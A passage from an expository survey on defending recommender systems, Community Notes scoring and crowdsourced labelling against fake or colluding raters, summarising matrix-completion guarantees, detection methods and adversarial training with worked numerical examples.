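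Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, argue that weights of this kind favour the wrong raters, because a partisan who always votes with one side is easy to predict, and so is somebody who calls every note helpful. On ratings from the six months before the 2024 American election, they found that such weights rose sharply with how extreme a rater's factor was. Synthetic consensus could make this worse, because the attacker's accounts build their histories by rating as the model would predict for a given viewpoint. The model's errors on their ratings should therefore be small, and their weights large.

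Goyal and colleagues instead give each rater a quality sensitivity ρ, which multiplies the note's intercept in the model:

$$\hat r_{un}=\mu+i_u+\rho_u i_n+f_u f_n$$

To estimate ρ, the method takes each of a rater's ratings, subtracts the parts due to leniency and viewpoint, and checks how closely the rest follows the notes' estimated quality. If d is what remains of a rating after that subtraction, and λ is the penalty, the note's score is roughly

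$$i_n=\frac{\sum_u \rho_u d_{un}}{\sum_u \rho_u^2+\lambda}$$

A penalty pulls every ρ towards 1, where the model matches X's. The differences in the election data were modest. The median rater had a weight of 1.01, and the lowest 1 per cent had weights of 0.48 or less.

The researchers tested the method on 45 million ratings by 412,000 people. It needed 26 to 40 per cent fewer ratings than the standard model to reach the same accuracy. However, they measured accuracy against each model's own later estimates, so a model that quickly reached a wrong estimate and stayed there would also score well. They therefore repeated the comparison on artificial ratings of notes whose quality was known. When half the raters ignored quality, the squared error was 0.20 with the new method and 0.32 with the standard one.

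To test a coordinated attack, they formed 100 groups of 10 to 80 established raters. Each group gave the lowest rating to the same number of good notes from the other side. This is also a perturbation attack, because it adds hostile ratings to the records of existing users. The squared shift in the targeted notes' scores was 8 to 39 per cent smaller than under the standard model, which means the typical shift was only about 4 to 22 per cent smaller. The test does not show how many notes would have stayed above 0.40.

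The method works best against people who misbehave all the time. When Goyal and colleagues made some raters vote purely by side, at random or always "helpful", these raters' average weight fell to between 0.46 and 0.63. The researchers acknowledge that an adaptive attacker would rate honestly first and exploit the resulting reputation later. Suppose an account rates 100 notes with quality scores of 0.3 or −0.3 in perfect agreement with those scores, then votes down five good notes with scores of 0.4 as if their quality were −0.4. Under the study's penalty, it keeps a weight of about 0.87.

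Accounts built for synthetic consensus would probably keep even more, because their early ratings reflect each note's quality as well as their assumed viewpoint. Goyal and colleagues did not test that attack. They mention that the penalty could pull ρ towards zero instead of one, so new raters would have to earn their influence. This would make new accounts less useful to an attacker, but it would also slow the scoring of new notes.

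## Can a matrix be completed when some of its rows are forged?

A recommender can fill in honest users' ratings correctly even if some accounts are forged, but when attackers can choose what to rate, this has been proved only for very few forged accounts. The guarantees are much stronger when the operator decides who rates which item, or checks some items independently.

### Removing fake users first

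The most direct defence is to delete fake profiles before fitting the recommender. Mehta and Nejdl did this with PCA in 2009. They treated each user as a variable, counted missing ratings as zero, and flagged the users who contributed least to the first few principal directions. On hand-made profiles, they reported much better precision than earlier detectors, without training on known fakes.

The method works because fake users who rate randomly chosen filler items have few rated items in common with honest users. Suppose a site has 10,000 films, and each honest user has rated 50 of the 200 most popular ones and 50 of the others. Two honest users then share about 13 films on average. A fake user who rates 100 films chosen at random shares only about one with a typical honest user, so the fake ratings hardly vary together with anyone else's.

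An attacker can avoid this by rating the films that real people rate. The fakes that Li and colleagues designed imitate real users in this way, so they should be much harder to find with PCA. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Collaborative Filtering for Robust Recommendation*, point out that detectors generally depend on assumptions about the attack or on labelled examples of it. If an attack differs from those assumptions or examples, a detector may miss the fakes and remove real users instead.

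### Completing the table around the forgeries

The alternative is to complete the table and look for the forged rows at the same time. *Matrix completion with column manipulation* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2011) extends Outlier Pursuit, the robust PCA method that penalizes whole false records, to tables with missing values. It splits the table into a low-rank part and a part for forged rows, which have to add up to the table only where a rating is known. The low-rank part then supplies the missing ratings.

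Before solving this problem, the method limits how many ratings each user contributes, keeping a random selection from anyone who exceeds the limit. Otherwise an attacker could gain influence by having her accounts rate everything. Deleting the busiest accounts instead would also remove some honest people who rate a great deal.

The guarantee covers an injection attack in which the forged rows can contain any ratings of any items. The honest ratings must exactly fit a table of rank r, and each honest cell must be known with probability at least p, independently of the others. The attacker may know the honest users' true tastes, but her choices must not depend on which of their ratings are known. Chen and colleagues suspect that their proof needs this last condition but the method does not.

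Let γ be the number of forged users per honest user, and let μ measure how unevenly the pattern depends on individual users and items, as in robust PCA. For a table with n honest users and n items, the method almost certainly succeeds if

$$p\ge c_1\frac{\mu r\log^2 n}{n}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\gamma\le c_2\frac{p}{(\mu r)^{3/2}\log^3 n}$$

where the c's are constants. Success means that every honest user's row is completed exactly. Any forger whom the method fails to flag has ratings that fit the honest pattern, so she does no harm. The method cannot tell what a forger really likes, and it may also flag an honest user with unusual tastes, who would then get no reliable predictions.

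The logarithms make the guarantee weak for tables of ordinary size. Suppose 10,000 honest users have each rated about 1 per cent of 10,000 films, with one latent factor and μ = 1. If the constant is 1, the formula allows about 0.1 forged users. With a million users and a million films, it allows about four forged users.

Chen and colleagues also prove that once γ reaches 2p/(μr), an attacker can make any algorithm fail at least one time in 16. In the example with 10,000 users, this takes 200 forged accounts. Each film has about 100 honest ratings, so the attacker can outnumber the honest raters of one film. Her accounts follow the honest pattern on all other films, so there is no way to tell which ratings of this one are real.

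With ten latent factors, the limit falls to 20 accounts. For instance, the honest users might belong to ten groups of 1,000 with unrelated tastes. Each film would then have only about ten honest ratings from each group, and an attacker imitating one group would have to outnumber only those ten. In Shams and Leith's experiments, ratings from other clusters likewise gave the target cluster little protection.

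The method did better in simulations than the guarantee suggests. In one test on 400-by-400 tables, the forged users were identical, with ratings that matched a real user's known ratings and were random elsewhere. The method had consistently lower errors than ordinary matrix completion and a version of principal component pursuit, which is designed for scattered errors. When the forgers' ratings were random and independent, it recovered the tastes of 200 honest users among 800 forgers. Uncoordinated forgers are much easier to handle because their ratings don't form a pattern that competes with the honest users' pattern.

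Real ratings never fit a low-rank table exactly, so *Robust Matrix Completion* (2014) allows for noise and aims for a small error instead of exact recovery. It also drops the assumption that every cell is equally likely to be known. More recent work by Zhao and colleagues also handles unevenly observed tables, and they report their largest improvement over the usual convex method on these. But their method is designed for corrupted entries, not forged accounts.

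### When most raters are dishonest

An operator who can assign items to raters and judge a few items directly can find good items even when the reliable raters are a minority. Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, consider an operator who wants to find the best items in a large collection. A share α of the raters is reliable. The others know how the reliable raters behave, and can collude and give any ratings they like.

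The operator wants the best share β of the items, and will accept a set whose average quality is lower by at most t on a scale from 0 to 1. Each rater judges about k randomly assigned items, and the operator judges about k₀. With as many items as raters, the method succeeds with a probability of at least 99 per cent if, up to constants,

$$k\ge\frac{1}{\beta\alpha^3t^4}\qquad\text{and}\qquad k_0\ge\frac{\log\big(1/(\alpha\beta t)\big)}{\beta t^2}$$

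Neither number depends on the size of the collection, so checking ten million items takes the operator no more work than checking one million.

The operator's own ratings are needed when fewer than half the raters are honest. Without them, a dishonest group as large as the honest one could behave the same way but give the wrong items high ratings. As with forged clusters, no one could then tell from the data alone which group was honest.

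The method first estimates each rater's favourite items. Most pairs of raters have rated no items in common, so it cannot compare them directly. It therefore looks for a table X, with a row for each rater and values between 0 and 1, that has high values where raters gave high ratings and a small sum of singular values. Reliable raters agree on the best items, so their rows should be nearly identical, which keeps this sum small. The method then compares each row with the operator's ratings, averages the fraction α of rows that match best, and turns the average into a list of items.

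Each row of X may sum to at most β times the number of items. Without this limit, a spammer could gain influence by giving top ratings to half the items when only a tenth are good.

The reliable raters don't have to use the same scale as the operator. Some may be harsher than others, as long as they tend to prefer items that the operator considers clearly better. But their errors must be independent, and the operator must rate items after everyone else so that the attackers cannot react to the operator's ratings.

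The main weakness is the number of ratings each rater must supply. With α = 0.4, β = 0.5 and t = 0.2, the formulas give about 160 ratings for the operator and 20,000 for each rater, ignoring constants. Steinhardt and colleagues show that the operator's number is close to the minimum possible in some cases, but they do not think the raters' number is. They suggest a formula that might be the true requirement, still unproven when they wrote, which gives only about 57 ratings per rater in this example.

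Less accurate raters increase the work per rater further. If every item is either good or bad, and reliable raters agree with the operator 60 per cent of the time, the permitted loss of quality grows from t to 6t. Keeping the loss at 0.2 then multiplies the work per rater by about 1,300.

### Scoring workers by how often they agree

Companies that pay people online to label data have a similar problem, because they often don't know which workers are reliable. Ma and Olshevsky (2020), in *Adversarial Crowdsourcing Through Robust Rank-One Matrix Completion*, estimate reliability from how often workers agree. Suppose every question has two possible answers and worker i is right with probability pᵢ. Give the worker the score sᵢ = 2pᵢ − 1, which is 1 for somebody who is always right and 0 for somebody who guesses. If workers make their errors independently, then

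$$2\Pr[\,i\text{ and }j\text{ agree}\,]-1=s_is_j$$

A worker who is right 90 per cent of the time has a score of 0.8, and one who is right 80 per cent of the time has a score of 0.6. They agree on 74 per cent of questions, so both sides of the equation equal 0.48.

A table of these values for all pairs of workers has rank one, but some entries are missing because many pairs never answer the same question. A dishonest worker also corrupts a whole row and column. Completing the table reveals the scores, which the company can use to give better workers more weight when it combines their answers.

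The algorithm starts with guesses for the scores and updates them in turn. To update one worker's score, it divides each known value in her row by the other worker's current score. If these scores are correct, every honest partner gives the same result. Suppose four honest partners give 0.8 and an adversary gives 3. Averaging all five would give 1.24, but the algorithm first discards up to F values above the worker's current score and up to F below it. With F = 1, it drops the 3 and returns 0.8. It works with absolute values and determines the signs afterwards.

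This filtering works only if the honest workers are well connected. No worker may share questions with more than F adversaries, and the network of shared questions must have no weak points. In any two separate groups of rows and columns, at least one member must have 2F + 1 or more links outside its own group. Ma and Olshevsky prove that this condition is both necessary and sufficient for their algorithm. If the company creates the network at random, each of n workers needs roughly

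$$\log n+2F\log\log n$$

partners. With 1,000 workers, tolerating ten adversarial partners takes about 46 partners in all.

With n workers, a random network can tolerate a share of adversaries of about 1/(2 log log n). This share falls so slowly as n grows that it is still 16 per cent for ten billion workers. An earlier method by Kleindessner and Awasthi can tolerate nearly half, but it needs most workers to answer most of the questions.

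The researchers tested their method against a perturbation attack, corrupting the answers of randomly chosen workers in 17 public datasets. It made the fewest errors on 16 of them. On five large datasets, it was the only method that still worked when about half the workers were corrupt. It did badly on the remaining dataset, where the normal workers also seemed unreliable, and other methods did better on some uncorrupted datasets. The most damaging adversaries gave some correct answers, acted together and held central positions in the network.

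Review sites can't easily meet the condition on the network, because customers choose which restaurants to rate. In a sparse network, even a few fake accounts may defeat the guarantee. Ma and Olshevsky suggest asking users to rate certain items to create more links, much as X's population-sample filter relies on ratings that X has requested. Their method also gives each worker a single score, so it cannot represent a recommender whose users have many different tastes.

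### True ratings can mislead too

An attacker may be able to spoil matrix completion without entering any false ratings. *Non-Convex Matrix Completion Against a Semi-Random Adversary* (Cheng and Ge, 2018) studies a semi-random model in which each cell of the table is first revealed with probability p. An adversary who can see the whole true table then reveals any further cells she likes, always with their correct values.

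Extra true ratings cannot harm the convex method, which looks for the table with the smallest sum of singular values that matches all known ratings. The true table still matches them, and any other table has more ratings to match. But most recommenders fit latent factors directly because this is much faster, and those methods can get stuck in a local minimum.

For example, suppose every true rating is 1, and the users and films are each split into two equal halves. The recommender has 90 per cent of the ratings where user and film belong to the same half, and 10 per cent of the others. With one latent factor, the correct solution gives every user and film a factor of 1. But the fitting can stop when the factors are about 0.89 in one half and −0.89 in the other. The recommender then predicts 0.8 within each half and −0.8 across the halves.

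This solution is badly wrong, but any small change makes the fit worse. To correct it, the algorithm would have to move one half's factors through zero. The squared error on that half's own ratings, which are plentiful, would rise from 0.04 to 1 on the way.

Many methods try to avoid such traps by starting from the main singular vectors of the known ratings. Cheng and Ge give another example, with two latent factors, in which some cells are known only twice as often as others. One of the two starting directions is then at right angles to everything in the true pattern. Weighting users and films by their number of ratings does not help, because every row and column in both examples has about the same number of ratings.

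Their remedy is to weight individual ratings. In the example with two halves, giving each same-half rating a ninth of the weight of the others would restore the balance. The algorithm doesn't know which ratings the adversary revealed, so it treats users and films as a network in which each known rating is a link. It then looks for weights that make this network behave like one in which every user has rated every film. Suitable weights must exist, because the ratings revealed by chance would work if all the others had a weight of zero. The recommender then fits its factors to the weighted squared errors:

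$$\sum_{(i,j)\in\Omega}w_{ij}\,(r_{ij}-u_i\cdot v_j)^2$$

Finding the weights takes little more time than reading the ratings. With some added penalties, every solution at which the fitting can stop is then close to the truth. To keep the squared error below a share t of the table's total sum of squares, the proof requires

$$p\ge C\,\frac{(\mu r\kappa)^6\log n}{n\,t^2}$$

where κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value of the true table. The sixth power makes this demanding. With a million users, a million films, two latent factors and t = 0.1, p has to be about 9 per cent even if C, μ and κ are all 1. With ten factors, the formula asks for a probability above 1.

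The remedy protects only against a misleading selection of true ratings, so it would not stop fake profiles. But uneven ratings are normal even without an adversary, because people mostly rate things they chose to buy or watch.

An operator can also identify which predictions depend on too few ratings. Chen, Xi and Yu (2024), in *Entry-Specific Matrix Estimation under Arbitrary Sampling Patterns*, do this for a simple model in which a rating is the sum of a user effect and an item effect. They treat each known rating as an electrical resistor between a user and an item, and show that the smallest achievable squared error for a missing rating is proportional to the resistance between its user and item. The resistance is 3 if a single chain of three ratings connects them, and 0.3 if ten separate chains of that length do. They do not consider an attacker, but one could easily change a prediction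 that depends on a single chain by forging a rating in it.

### Limiting the damage in working recommenders

PORE, a framework from 2023, offers a guarantee for any recommender by training many copies of it, each on a small random sample of users. It recommends the items that the copies choose most often for a given user. If there are few fake users, most samples contain none, so the attacker can influence only a minority of the copies.

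Suppose there are 10,000 real users, each sample has 200 users, and an attacker adds 16 fakes. About 72 per cent of samples contain no fakes. If, without the attack, 60 per cent of the copies would have recommended a film to somebody, at least 43.4 per cent still do. A rival film that 20 per cent would have recommended can reach at most 42.1 per cent, even if every copy whose sample contains a fake recommends it. The first film therefore stays ahead whatever ratings the fakes give, but this is no longer certain with 17 fakes.

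Smaller samples protect against more fakes. With 50 users in each sample and the same percentages, the film would be safe against 67 fakes. But a recommender trained on only 50 users is likely to be less accurate, and its copies' recommendations will vary more, which narrows the leads that the guarantee depends on.

PORE uses this reasoning to certify that at least a certain number of a user's recommendations survive an attack with a given number of fake users. This limits how much of the list an attacker can spoil. It is less useful against an attacker who wants to promote one product, because even a guarantee that nine out of ten recommendations survive leaves room for that product.

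Adversarial training gives no such certificate, but it doesn't require the operator to detect fakes or train many recommenders. Fake users do their damage by shifting the latent factors, so the operator trains the recommender to work well even when its factors are slightly wrong. If Θ stands for all the factors and ℓ(Θ) is the usual measure of error, training minimises

$$\ell(\Theta)+\lambda\max_{\|\Delta\|\le d}\ell(\Theta+\Delta)$$

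The second term is the error after the most harmful change Δ of length d or less. Suppose a user with a factor of 1 prefers film A, whose factor is 0.6, to film B, whose factor is 0.5. Lowering A's factor and raising B's by just over 0.05 each would reverse their order. Adversarial training penalises such a small gap and pushes the two factors further apart.

In image recognition, adversarial training tends to make a model less accurate on ordinary images, but studies of recommenders have found that it can improve recommendations even without an attack. Zhang and colleagues offer an explanation, using a simplified recommender with one item and ratings of 1 or −1. They prove that after some ordinary training, one round of adversarial training gives a lower error than another ordinary round, with or without fake users. The result holds if the permitted change is not too large and users with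 the same rating have similar factors.

Because the permitted change can be larger for users with larger factors, Zhang and colleagues set its size separately for each user. They report that this improved recommendations by an average of 13.84 per cent over the same recommender without adversarial training. It also cut the average success rate of attacks by 44.92 per cent compared with the best earlier defence they tested. For example, an attack that reached 10 per cent of users under that defence would reach about 5.5 per cent under the new method. The theorems compare one round of training with another, so they do not establish how many fake users a recommender can withstand.
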